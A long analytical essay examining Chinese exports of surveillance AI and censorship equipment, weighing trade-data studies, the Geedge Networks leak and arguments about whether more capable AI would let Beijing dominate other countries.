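A search of published sources can't find secret contracts, though. American companies may keep quiet about sales to autocracies to avoid bad publicity at home, which would make China look unusual for selling to them. The economists repeated their comparisons of exporters without the United States and got similar results. They had no such check for contracts that buyers keep secret. If autocracies hide more contracts than democracies do, the study understates how much autocracies buy.

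The data also count deals rather than money, so a city's whole camera network counts the same as the security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau. Among the roughly 5% of deals whose value the economists knew, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for deals from other countries. A few very large contracts could change the total value of either group's deals without changing its median.

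### Which governments buy, and from whom

China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, or about 15% of the total. The United States had 215. China's sales were also more widely spread. Of the 100 largest economies, which the economists used for their main analysis, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

The study sorts governments by their Polity score, a standard rating of how democratic a country's institutions are. It calls countries with a score of 7 or more strong democracies and puts everyone else in one group, so that group includes flawed but competitive democracies as well as absolute monarchies. These are the average numbers of deals per country over the whole period:

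| Seller | Average strong democracy | Average autocracy or weak democracy |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as many systems in total as autocracies and weak democracies did. They are also richer, with typical economies about three times as large. China supplied about a tenth of the deals in strong democracies and about a quarter in the less democratic group. Nearly two-thirds of that group's deals came from countries other than China and the United States, so a government that could not buy from China would have had other suppliers.

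*The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) gives Saudi Arabia as an example of a government that deliberately buys from many countries. Huawei had a contract to build safe cities there, the British arms company BAE supplied mass surveillance systems, and the Japanese company NEC supplied facial recognition cameras. European and American companies have also sold AI surveillance tools to China, and some of these reached an organisation in Xinjiang.

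Feldstein's index counts the governments that use surveillance systems from any country, not just China. The updated version, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index* (Feldstein, 2022), found such systems in 97 of 179 countries, including 52 democracies. Facial recognition in public places was the most common type, in 78 countries, and 64 had smart city or safe city platforms. WRAL TechWire reported that Feldstein had expected to find the technology mostly in the Gulf states and countries close to China, and was surprised by how many democracies in Europe and elsewhere were installing it.

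The index does not separate lawful uses from abuses, so a democracy that searches for murder suspects counts the same as a dictatorship that searches for protesters. The index shows that owning surveillance AI is a poor sign of a country's type of government.

### Does China favour autocracies?

A simple count of deals can mislead, because poor countries buy less of most technologies and countries trade more with their neighbours. The economists therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as those related to robotics, drones and genomics, using 16 categories of UN trade data. If autocracies bought more of everything from China, their purchases of surveillance AI would not be unusual. For each product, the economists recorded only whether one country sold any to another, because the number of AI deals is hard to compare with the dollar values in customs records.

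At a given level of wealth and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were about four percentage points less likely than strong democracies to buy an ordinary advanced product from another country, but only about half a point less likely to buy surveillance AI. The study describes these governments as more likely to import surveillance AI in the sense that they did so more than their other purchases would suggest. They were not clearly more likely to import it than strong democracies.

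The difference is much larger for Chinese sales. An autocracy or weak democracy was 22 percentage points more likely than a similar strong democracy to buy surveillance AI from China, relative to other advanced products from China. China's surveillance AI exports had the strongest bias toward autocracies and weak democracies of any exporter's, and its exports of other advanced technologies had no such bias. The difference was close to zero for American sales.

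The 22-point estimate is uncertain, with a margin of about 2 to 42 points. Some of the bias might reflect American restraint, because IBM, Microsoft and Google have each restricted such sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018. When the economists used only earlier deals, the Chinese bias fell to 17 points, which is statistically significant only by a loose standard. American sales already leaned towards strong democracies before 2018, so the restrictions do not explain that pattern. The paper prints identical Chinese results for the check on earlier deals and a separate check that uses only deals from Feldstein's sources, so one set may be a copying error.

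*Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) found little relationship between a country's level of democracy and whether it had a Chinese police platform. Greitens's team found these platforms in at least 80 countries, including France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia. They counted only systems that combine data from several sources in a command centre, which excluded cities that had only bought Chinese cameras.

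The two findings are compatible. China sells to all kinds of governments, but less democratic ones buy more from it than expected given their wealth and other trade. This bias is clear only after the economists adjust for those two factors. Without the adjustment, the average autocracy or weak democracy made only 0.6 more deals with China than the average strong democracy, and the numbers vary so much among countries that this gap could be chance.

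### Crime, traffic fines and ties with Beijing

Greitens also found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms. City and regional officials often make the decision, and they worry more about murders and robberies than about competition between the United States and China. Huawei adjusts its sales pitch to local concerns, emphasizing extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America, and data management and the environment in Europe.

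In the Philippines, the government agreed in 2018 to install 12,000 cameras with help from Huawei and a Chinese construction company. The project was meant to cut crime by 15% and improve response times by 25%. China's Eximbank, a state lender, was to provide about 94% of the money. Philippine legislators objected over data security, and the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would manage the system. The government wanted less crime, and the Chinese loan made the project much easier to afford.

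Price and availability matter in Africa too. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) argues that governments there choose Chinese platforms partly because the platforms are available and affordable, and partly because governments expect them to improve public safety and make up for weak infrastructure. It warns against both treating African governments as passive recipients and exaggerating how freely they choose.

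Some buyers hope the cameras will raise enough money to cover their cost. PONARS Eurasia's *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Projects Expand in Eurasian Cities* reports that Tajikistan will take two decades to repay Huawei a $20.9 million loan for cameras in its largest cities, and that it is relying on automatic traffic fines to raise money. Tajikistan pursues its critics abroad, so it may also have other uses for the cameras.

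Demand doesn't explain everything. Greitens found that countries of strategic importance to China were also more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance platforms. Her testimony to a US congressional commission, *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration* (Greitens, 2025), reported newer work with Edward Goldring in which the strongest predictor was whether a country had a strategic partnership with China, and how close it was. Beraja and colleagues, by contrast, found that countries receiving Chinese aid were no more likely to buy its surveillance AI. We can't tell from the partnership correlation whether Beijing promotes sales to its partners or whether police chiefs in those countries just have more contact with Chinese companies.

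### Purchases in years of unrest

The trade study also tested whether governments buy these systems when their own people protest. It measured unrest using more than 18 million events worldwide from GDELT, the database of news events that the economists had used for China. It compared each country with itself from year to year, allowing for changes that affected all countries.

When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the country's chance of buying surveillance AI from China in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases had not risen in the two years before the unrest, and they were not clearly higher in the two years after it. In strong democracies, purchases did not increase with unrest.

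Chinese investment, construction and sales of advanced technologies other than surveillance AI did not rise in years of unrest, which counts against the idea that China simply becomes more active when a country has unrest. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to imports of surveillance AI, as one would expect if worried governments were strengthening their police and armies.

But this evidence is less precise than the same economists' evidence from inside China, because they know only the year of each foreign deal. A city might sign a contract in February and have its first large protest in October, and the data would still link the two. Planning and financing a safe city system can also take a long time, so some deals signed in a year of unrest probably began earlier.

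The measure of unrest is also very broad. It includes threats, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence, so an angry public debate about a camera contract could itself count. News coverage may be another problem, because if journalists pay more attention to a country in a turbulent year, they will report more unrest there and may uncover more surveillance deals.

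It is unclear whether governments facing unrest want Chinese systems specifically. The economists found no statistically significant rise in purchases from the United States in years of unrest. However, their estimates for American sales (0.11 to 0.24) were larger than those for Chinese sales (0.07 to 0.10), though far less precise, and the two sets may not use quite the same scale. The figures therefore do not establish that American sales rise in years of unrest, or that Chinese sales rise more than American ones.

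Even with these problems, the timing suggests that buyers' fears drive many of the purchases. If Beijing were distributing surveillance systems on its own schedule, sales probably wouldn't follow unrest in the buyers' countries. But Beijing could also exploit a crisis by offering help to a frightened government, and the trade data would look the same.

When an autocrat buys facial recognition because of protests, the purchase may help the regime survive, even if the Chinese company wants only the money and the Chinese government has no preference about who rules the country.

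### Weaker elections after the purchases

To test this, the economists looked at how elections changed in 46 autocracies and weak democracies between the mid-2000s and about 2020, using an index of, among other things, whether opposition candidates could run, whether the media favoured the government and whether the election was violent. Scores fell more in countries that bought more surveillance AI from China in years of high unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in such purchases was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 on the index, about as large as the standard deviation among these countries.

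The economists suggest that the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten its control. They do not claim that the purchases caused the decline. A president who plans to rig the next election has good reason to buy cameras, harass the opposition and take over television stations in the same few years, and the election might have been just as unfair without the cameras.

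Several of their other results support this caution. Elections declined by about the same amount where governments had bought from the United States in years of unrest, although that estimate is less certain. If American and Chinese systems are associated with similar declines, the buyer's intentions probably matter more than the seller's. When the economists counted only purchases for smart cities, the category closest to public surveillance, the decline was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

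The way the index is scored also links it to unrest, because riots after an election lower a country's score. The decline remained when the economists accounted for total unrest, so this isn't the whole explanation. It is also hard to tell how many purchases the result depends on, because the paper gives two definitions of a year of high unrest. The text sets the threshold at the median, but a note to the results sets it at one standard deviation above average, which far fewer years would reach.

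The study also found that, of these countries, only 1 of the 21 that had bought the most from China in years of unrest became a stable democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that had bought less. This would be consistent with surveillance helping autocrats stay in power, but with groups this small, a gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Countries that bought a lot may also have had more determined autocrats to begin with.

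Popular summaries have been less careful. Project Syndicate says a 2024 article by the same economists concluded that China's facial recognition exports "are eroding democratic institutions". The trade data show that purchases and democratic decline were correlated, but not that one caused the other.

### Do the systems work?

Surveillance systems that don't work can't cut crime or keep a ruler in power. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its safe city system covered. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* compared this with figures from the Kenyan police, who reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities with the equipment. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before Huawei installed the system.

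Feldstein describes similar disappointments elsewhere. Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed flat or rose over the next several years. People he spoke to in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater", which might intimidate people without making them safer. He attributes the failures to a lack of skills and capacity, and to equipment that does not work well together.

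These comparisons are good reason to distrust the sellers' figures, but they don't prove that the cameras had no effect. Crime might have risen even more without them, Punjab is much larger than Lahore, and better surveillance can lead police to record crimes they would previously have missed. In 2020 Greitens judged that rigorous evidence on what Chinese platforms do outside China was "thin to nonexistent".

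A system that fails to stop burglars may still help police follow a few opposition politicians, because police can watch a short list of people much more closely. Greitens cites reports of political surveillance in Uganda, Zambia and Ecuador. She points out that the same system could both make a city safer and help the government repress its opponents.

In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter provide the most direct evidence on repression. They tested whether Huawei technology led governments to expand digital surveillance, shut down or filter the internet, and punish people for what they wrote online. They estimated what would have happened without the technology from the records of countries that had not received it, a stronger method than comparing buyers before and after a purchase.

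Carter and Carter found that the effect depended on a country's existing political institutions. An earlier version of *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, which covered Africa, suggests this is because elected governments usually face transparency laws, independent media and a greater risk of prosecution if they use technology to violate people's rights, while autocrats face fewer such limits. Carter and Carter mostly studied outcomes related to the internet, so their results are weaker evidence about street cameras.

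Gagliardone (2020) found that more Chinese funding for communications in Africa had not led to more authoritarianism or to wider adoption of a Chinese model of the internet. The effect could still depend on the buyer, because a continent-wide trend can hide increased repression in a few autocracies. But the finding counts against the idea that countries import China's political system along with its equipment.

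Elections alone do not prevent abuse. Feldstein reports that police in India use facial recognition in searches that often target poor neighbourhoods with many Muslims and migrants. He is particularly worried about "swing states", which combine democratic and autocratic features. Of the 67 countries he puts in this group, 44 had AI surveillance in 2022. Governments in swing states face fewer limits than those in strong democracies, but courts, journalists and campaigners can still challenge how officials use the technology.

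There is much less evidence about recent purchases. The trade study's data end in 2021, and the latest sources in Feldstein's index date from March 2022. In *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei*, Nyabiage reports on a newer survey that found that Nigeria was Africa's largest market for Chinese surveillance equipment and that Chinese credit was still helping governments buy it. Sales figures alone cannot show whether newer AI has made the equipment more effective. Many older systems failed because the buyers lacked skilled staff, and software that could do more of the staff's work might change the results even if the same governments kept buying for the same reasons.

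## Does selling surveillance systems serve a state plan or give Beijing power over the buyers?

Trade figures show who bought a surveillance system, but not what the seller wanted or how much control it kept. A leak from a Chinese company offers evidence on both points. On 11 September 2025, the hacktivist group Enlace Hacktivista published about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, which sells internet censorship equipment, and from MESA Lab, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Most of the data is an archive of software packages, but the rest includes source code, manuals and the tickets engineers used to track their work for customers.

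Geedge, the company, and MESA, the laboratory, are closely related. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall (the system that blocks foreign websites in China), set up a national laboratory in 2008, and some of its staff formed MESA in 2012. Fang co-founded Geedge in 2018. Wu reports in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that Fang became Geedge's chief scientist, a MESA researcher became its chief technology officer, and the names of many other MESA staff and students appear in the company's code records.

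### What Geedge sells

Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, sits inside an internet provider's network, between users and the rest of the internet. It inspects passing data to work out which sites and apps people are using. Operators can read any traffic that isn't encrypted, and the software searches encrypted traffic for patterns that indicate a VPN or a messaging app, which the government can then block for one person, a region or the whole country. Officials use a second program, Cyber Narrator, to search the records and see where mobile users are. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* adds that operators can use the gateway to infect people's devices with malware, and that those in Myanmar reportedly monitor up to 81 million connections at once.

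InterSecLab, a research group that studied more than 100,000 of the leaked documents, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify. Kazakhstan was the first, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes*. Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, after war broke out in the Tigray region, and in Myanmar in 2023, two years after the army overthrew the elected government. It helped the junta block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. The dates in Ethiopia and Myanmar fit the pattern in the trade data, in which less democratic governments buy Chinese systems in years of unrest.

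In Pakistan, Geedge replaced the Canadian company Sandvine, which had ended its contract there under pressure from US sanctions. In 2023, Geedge began building on the hardware Sandvine had left behind. This means Pakistan's government had decided to monitor its citizens' internet use before Geedge arrived.

European companies also appear in the files. Geedge used licensing software from a subsidiary of the French defence group Thales to make its customers' access expire after a set time. Thales replied that Geedge's products did not need this software to work and that it had nothing to do with surveillance. The files also indicate that Geedge equipment was in the data centres of Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar with investors from Denmark, Norway and Britain. Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance.

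### Who controls the equipment after the sale

Customers make many of the daily decisions. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes a program that lets local staff choose which VPNs to block. Customers can also ask for new features, which Geedge then offers to its other customers. Geedge also shares what it learns with other customers. When one of its systems detects a VPN server in Pakistan, Geedge can add the server to a common database, and Ethiopia can block it almost immediately.

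But Geedge keeps a good deal of control. It sends software updates from China, and InterSecLab found that Geedge employees there managed customers' systems remotely. InterSecLab also found that Geedge had shared data about its customers' internet users with students at MESA.

*Geedge Cases*, a separate analysis by Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, supports part of this finding. The researchers extracted almost seven million web addresses from the leak and tested which ones China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria blocked. The file with the most blocked addresses was in MESA's code repository, under a label that InterSecLab had identified as Ethiopia. The addresses seemed to come from tapped internet traffic. The file does not show who visited the sites, but its presence in MESA's repository suggests that data from Ethiopia's network reached a Chinese state laboratory.

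It is less clear whether the data went any further. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that Party officials have access too, because Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) says that Chinese-built systems abroad could give Beijing a back door into the data, but that the Geedge documents do not show this happening. Both accounts fit the evidence, since Chinese intelligence officers could probably demand the data but nobody has produced a record of them doing so.

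### Profit and state loans

Exporting a surveillance system could earn a profit, win diplomatic favour, give Beijing data or leverage, or spread its model of government. A single sale might do all of these, but profit is the easiest motive to document.

In January 2024 Fang said that Geedge wanted to expand abroad, with Belt and Road countries as a priority. The company advertised for staff willing to spend three to six months in countries such as Pakistan, Malaysia, Bahrain, Algeria and India. India is a rival of China and has refused to join the Belt and Road, so Geedge seems to have been looking for customers beyond the countries friendly to Beijing, though the advertising does not prove that it found any in India.

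Much of what the files describe is routine at Western software companies, including feature requests, expiring licences and foreign postings. In Pakistan, Geedge had the same customer as a Western software company. Geedge differs most from an ordinary exporter in its ties to a state laboratory that received customers' data.

These companies' pursuit of profit is hard to separate from state policy because the Chinese state is their most important customer at home. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a hybrid system in which for-profit firms do much of China's censorship, surveillance and propaganda.

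The state also helps to pay for exports. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) points out that Huawei has the same commercial incentives as its Western competitors, plus extra rewards from the party-state. Chinese state banks have lent African governments money on easy terms to hire Huawei to build national networks. These loans show that Beijing wants the sales, but not why. Many governments lend money to help their exporters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Digital Silk Road* lists both commercial and political aims for the Digital Silk Road, the part of the Belt and Road that covers digital technology. They include finding foreign buyers for surplus industrial output, collecting data and manipulating politics abroad.

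Prices would help settle whether these sales serve a state plan. If Geedge sold its equipment to Myanmar at a heavy loss, somebody in Beijing was probably covering it for political reasons. But Tong and Cai report that the leak contains little about prices or contract terms and no explicit orders from the state. They still conclude that the goal is to consolidate Beijing's global power, mainly because the sales match priorities in China's five-year plans and its Belt and Road documents. This match is weak evidence that any particular sale was part of a state plan, because Chinese companies have good reason to present whatever they sell as a national priority.

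### Diplomatic favour

Weber argues that China has a political motive for these sales in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, another report for the National Endowment for Democracy. In his view, autocrats are more willing than democracies to form close political and security ties with Beijing, so China benefits when its equipment helps them stay in power. He also describes how China makes the equipment affordable through free trials, subsidised prices, state loans and a deal that let Ecuador pay in oil.

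Greitens and Goldring found a link between Chinese police platforms and strategic partnerships, which is consistent with Weber's argument. But the favour China wins from one government may not last under the next. Ecuador bought its system under President Rafael Correa, and his successor, Lenín Moreno, moved the country closer to Washington.

The best-known cases of Huawei staff directly helping governments spy on opponents come from Uganda and Zambia. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan police read the messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician. The police then broke up rallies he had planned and arrested him and dozens of his supporters. The newspaper also reported that Huawei employees in Zambia had helped the government get into the phones and Facebook pages of opposition bloggers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) cited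 both cases in testimony warning that China's model of digital authoritarianism was spreading.

Huawei denied the report and said it had never engaged in hacking. The newspaper found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of or approved the work, or that anyone had spied for Beijing. The targets were opponents of the Ugandan and Zambian governments rather than critics of China. If the report is right, the technicians were doing what an important customer had asked, which harmed the people arrested but did not require a plan in Beijing.

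### Training foreign police

The Chinese state is more directly involved in police training. In 2022 Xi launched the Global Security Initiative, his programme for security cooperation with other countries. In 2024 Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, said China would train 3,000 foreign police officers over the following year. Companies also run courses. Weber reports that Meiya Pico, which sells tools for extracting evidence from phones and computers, has trained police in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

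Many safe city systems have disappointed because nobody had the skills to run them, so training could strengthen a buyer's police more than equipment does. Through training, Chinese police also make friends in foreign forces who may help Beijing find exiles. Weber expects police in countries such as Thailand, which already hands over Chinese dissidents, to use their new tools partly for that purpose.

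Training foreign police is not unusual, and the United States has run academies for foreign officers since the 1990s. The content of the Chinese courses matters more than the number of officers who attend, because a class on tracing stolen phones is much less worrying than one on stopping a protest before it starts.

### Data and leverage

In 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built, had sent their contents to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. If the report is true, Beijing learned a great deal about African governments' negotiating positions, which is valuable in the same way as any successful espionage.

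To have leverage, Beijing would need not only information but also a way to harm a buyer who disobeyed, perhaps by switching off a system, withholding updates or publishing embarrassing messages. In *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, Carrozza (2025) draws on Chinese-language texts to argue that the Digital Silk Road makes countries dependent on Chinese technology. According to Mueller and Yoo, this can happen when a country's applications rely on features that only Huawei's network equipment provides, which makes changing suppliers slow and expensive.

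Pakistan's experience suggests that buyers of censorship equipment are harder to coerce. When American pressure drove out its Canadian supplier, Pakistan kept the hardware, hired Geedge and continued the surveillance. If Beijing wanted to punish a customer, it would do roughly the same thing by cutting off supply, and the customer might likewise find a replacement in Europe or Israel.

That could change if Chinese systems became much better than anything else for sale, or if a ruler could not stay in power for the months it took to replace them. Geedge's remote access also creates a danger beyond that of a supplier leaving, as Sandvine did. A company that can see the opposition's internet traffic may be able to see the government's too.

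### Spreading a model of government

Many critics think China is exporting its way of governing along with its equipment. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that campaigns for free expression, describes the Digital Silk Road as a platform for advancing China's model of digital authoritarianism. Weber argues that each country that copies Chinese methods makes them look more normal and raises China's prestige. He cites Pakistan, Nepal and Cambodia, which have pursued gateways that would send all their international internet traffic through a single government-controlled point.

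*The Beijing Effect*, a law article, attributes China's influence to both Chinese "push" and local "pull", and rejects the idea that China exports one model to everybody. It argues that governments in developing countries want Chinese-built networks and copy China's data rules for reasons of their own. Geedge's customers fit this account fairly well, because they asked for features and helped decide what to block. But China may also want to spread its model, even where buyers ask for the technology.

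Huawei's New IP proposal shows how hard it is to identify the motive. In 2019, Huawei proposed a new internet protocol, a set of technical rules that computers follow to exchange data, to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Critics said New IP would build authoritarian control into the internet, partly because it reportedly included a command for cutting off communications. Several governments objected, and the proposal failed.

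Mueller and Yoo doubt that repression was the purpose of New IP. China can already censor its internet very effectively through licences, state-controlled connections to the outside world, legal liability for companies and real-name registration rules, so it did not need to redesign the global internet. But Huawei had a good commercial reason to want New IP. Ordinary network hardware was becoming cheaper and easier to replace, and a more complicated network would need more of the expensive equipment that Huawei makes. Mueller and Yoo conclude that an economic motive is at least as plausible as a political one.

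### Does Chinese infrastructure make governments authoritarian?

Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller also question whether exporting infrastructure would spread authoritarianism, even if Beijing wanted it to. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, quotes them in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a ChinAI reply to Anthropic's paper on 2028. They compare the fear of Chinese networks with the old American hope that the internet would bring democracy everywhere, which it did not do in China, Russia or Iran. By the same reasoning, they argue, a more state-controlled internet should not increase digital repression by governments that are not already authoritarian.

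The comparison works better for cables and routers than for the products in the Geedge leak. Dissidents and police can both use an ordinary internet connection, so its political effects depend on who makes better use of it. Only the government and its contractors operate a Tiangou gateway, and its purpose is to block and monitor. Yoo and Mueller were writing about internet infrastructure in general, two years before the leak.

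Carter and Carter found that the effect of Huawei technology in Africa depended on a country's existing institutions. In autocracies, which received 81% of Huawei's transfers to the continent, the technology led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns and targeted repression. In democracies, it may have slightly reduced human rights abuses, although that estimate is less reliable.

These results support Yoo and Mueller's narrow claim that Chinese equipment does not turn democracies into dictatorships. They also show that this claim leaves out a lot, since a dictatorship that gets better at finding its opponents puts them in more danger without changing its type of government.

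Countries between democracy and autocracy are the hardest cases for Yoo and Mueller. Freedom House rated Zambia partly free, yet its elected government allegedly used Huawei's help against opposition bloggers. The opposition still won the presidency in 2021. Equipment can also outlast the government that bought it, so an elected president may buy a system to catch kidnappers and a successor may use it on journalists.

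### Export controls in Beijing and Washington

Beijing could restrict exports if it wanted to limit the spread of surveillance technology. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

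The reported terms would affect surveillance tools only indirectly. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, so it could apply to a command centre in Nairobi that ran such a model on its own servers. It does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so police abroad could still use a service that ran in China. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. Geedge's gateway relies heavily on traffic inspection and open-source components, and much of it might fall outside the rules.

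The controls could still produce better evidence of what Beijing wants. ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. If officials knowingly approved a surveillance model for Myanmar's junta, or refused one to a government that had displeased them, the state would have made the decision, which may not be true of Geedge's sales.

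American controls may already have affected Geedge. Benson and Goldstein found that its researchers wanted to use large language models to combine data on people's movements, contacts and browsing, and to predict who would become "harmful". In 2024 the researchers complained of a shortage of advanced chips and turned to simpler methods. Benson and Goldstein, who favour stricter US controls, think the shortage slowed the work, but acknowledge that it is unclear what the systems can do. If the predictions ever work, Geedge could offer them to its foreign customers in a software update.

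### Helping autocrats survive and ruling them

Minxin Pei argues that China's system depends on its informants and organisation. Weber answers arguments like this by pointing out that many autocracies already have large security forces. Iran's Basij militia alone had around a million members in 2022, in a country of 89 million. If Weber is right, Chinese equipment could be quite effective abroad, but Iran's militia, prisons and courts would still take orders from Tehran.

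Foreign help with repression has not always made governments obey the country that helped them. The CIA helped the shah of Iran set up his secret police in 1957, and the United States remained his most important ally. Yet in 1973 he helped push through a huge rise in the price of oil, which badly hurt the American economy.

Beijing has reasons to want friendly autocrats to survive even if it doesn't seek to rule them. These autocrats may return Uyghur exiles, keep quiet about the camps and make one-party rule look normal. All of this helps protect the Party's own rule, so even proof that it had planned Geedge's sales would not show whether it sought dominance abroad or mainly wanted security at home.

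The published accounts of the leak describe governments that chose their own targets and paid a Chinese company to help. They do not describe Beijing ordering Kazakhstan to watch particular Kazakh politicians, or threatening to disable Pakistan's system unless Pakistan changed a policy unrelated to China's security. Either would be stronger evidence of dominance.

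## Would much more capable AI turn control at home into dominance abroad?

So far, China has dealt with its neighbours, exiles and surveillance customers while others could still resist it. An invasion of Taiwan might fail, sanctions would hurt the Chinese economy, and Beijing has to ask Thailand for the Uyghurs it wants back. Amodei and Aschenbrenner warn about a China without these limits, which might behave very differently.

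### Enforcers who never refuse

Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and Amodei argues that most people refuse to be cruel past some point. AI could remove that limit on autocrats. Anthropic emphasizes scale more, since a government that depends on human enforcers can watch and punish only as many people as those enforcers can reach.

Human refusal to follow orders has sometimes mattered a great deal. In August 1991, a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Such refusal has mattered less in China. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but a military court sent him to prison and other units carried out the massacre.

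Staffing is probably the tighter limit for the Party. It sent more than a million officials to live in people's homes in Xinjiang, a region of 26 million. At the same ratio, a campaign covering all of China would need about 54 million officials. Software could do much of their work, which would also ease the calibration dilemma.

All of this affects people in China first, because the Party already has the records and the courts there. To repress people in Indonesia, the Party would need their data, a way to punish them and a way to stop the Indonesian government from interfering. Amodei thinks powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and read the world's messages, which would supply the data. But punishing someone in Jakarta takes either armed drones or a police force that obeys Beijing, and Beijing would have neither unless it had already defeated the Indonesian government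 or taken control of it.

Amodei himself describes a future in which several powers with comparable AI divide the world, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each uses AI to repress its own population totally, but none conquers the others.

A shortage of enforcers also limits foreign rule. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave 20 troops or police per 1,000 residents as the usual minimum for controlling a hostile population. At that ratio, an occupier would need about 460,000 in Taiwan and 2.5 million in Japan, more than China's entire active armed forces. If drones could do most of the enforcement, a state could occupy countries it lacks the soldiers to control. But this would be true of any state with such drones, and it isn't evidence of which states would want to occupy others.

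AI could also make China more dangerous by concentrating power in its leader's hands. He could need fewer people to run the police and the army, which would leave fewer people able to stop him. If Jessica Weeks is right that unchecked leaders are more belligerent, China's neighbours would be in more danger even if the Party's aims stayed the same.

If much better AI made enforcement cheaper, the Party could do more to act on the motives it already has. Its police now concentrate on known activists and their relatives, but they could then try to hack, threaten or discredit every foreigner who criticises the Party's rule. The Party's desire to protect its rule would be reason enough to do this. These efforts would lead to dominance if Party leaders decided that they could not be safe while any foreign government tolerated their critics.

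### Aims that grow with power

The United States is the obvious example of a country whose aims grew with its power. It had the world's largest economy by about 1890, several years before it took colonies from Spain, and it hadn't planned that expansion. When Congress authorised force against Spain in April 1898, it renounced any intention of ruling Cuba. Three years later it insisted on a right to intervene there as a condition of ending the American occupation. Congress hadn't gone to war to govern the Philippines either, but a naval victory at Manila made it possible to take the islands.

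The United States was less inward-looking before 1890 than its lack of overseas colonies suggests. It had taken about half of Mexico's territory and driven Native Americans off most of their land. Anyone who counted that as foreign conquest would have been less surprised when it took the Philippines. Similarly, anyone who counts Tibet as a conquered country will be less reassured by China's record of settling border disputes.

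China has become much more powerful since 1990. It settled most of its land borders during that time, but it became more coercive at sea from 2007. AI of the kind Amodei describes would be a far bigger change than anything in those years, so neither trend is a reliable guide to how China would act with it.

If a country's aims grow with its power, there is more reason to fear a Party with overwhelming AI, but that reason has little to do with surveillance in Xinjiang. The argument raises the earlier calculation's starting estimate of how likely the Party is to seek dominance, which doesn't take its domestic record into account. It also raises the estimate for the United States, India or any other country that pulls far ahead.

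The Party's aims abroad might also shrink, because if it had nothing left to fear at home, it would have less reason to pursue Chinese students in Berlin. But security officials whose careers depend on finding enemies would probably keep finding them. No dictatorship has ever been that secure, so history offers little evidence of how one would behave.

### Aims a weak state might hide

Perhaps the Party already wants dominance and is waiting. China long followed the foreign policy maxim, usually credited to Deng Xiaoping, of hiding its strength and biding its time. A patient state with large ambitions would settle its borders, avoid distant wars and reassure other countries until it was strong enough to pursue those ambitions.

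If so, mild behaviour now is weak evidence of limited aims. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that the Party seeks dominance. Suppose also that a party seeking dominance would have a 90% chance of behaving mildly while weak, and an inward-looking party a 95% chance. Mild behaviour would then lower the estimate only from 20% to about 19%. Critics who point out that China has a single official military base abroad can't conclude much from it.

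However, the possibility of a hidden plan only explains why nobody has found one, and isn't a reason to believe that one exists. If both aggression and restraint would confirm the suspicion, nothing the Party did could count against it.

If a government's conduct in one situation is a poor guide to its conduct in another, then the campaign in Xinjiang, the evidence proponents prefer, is also a poor guide to how China would use AI abroad. The Party would face a very different situation when dealing with nuclear-armed states, or in a world where AI had removed its fear of unrest.

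Proponents argue that the Party has less need to pretend at home than abroad, because it already has overwhelming power over its own citizens. Its domestic record is therefore unlikely to be an act, but that record is only partial evidence of how the Party would behave abroad, because it concerns people the Party already rules.

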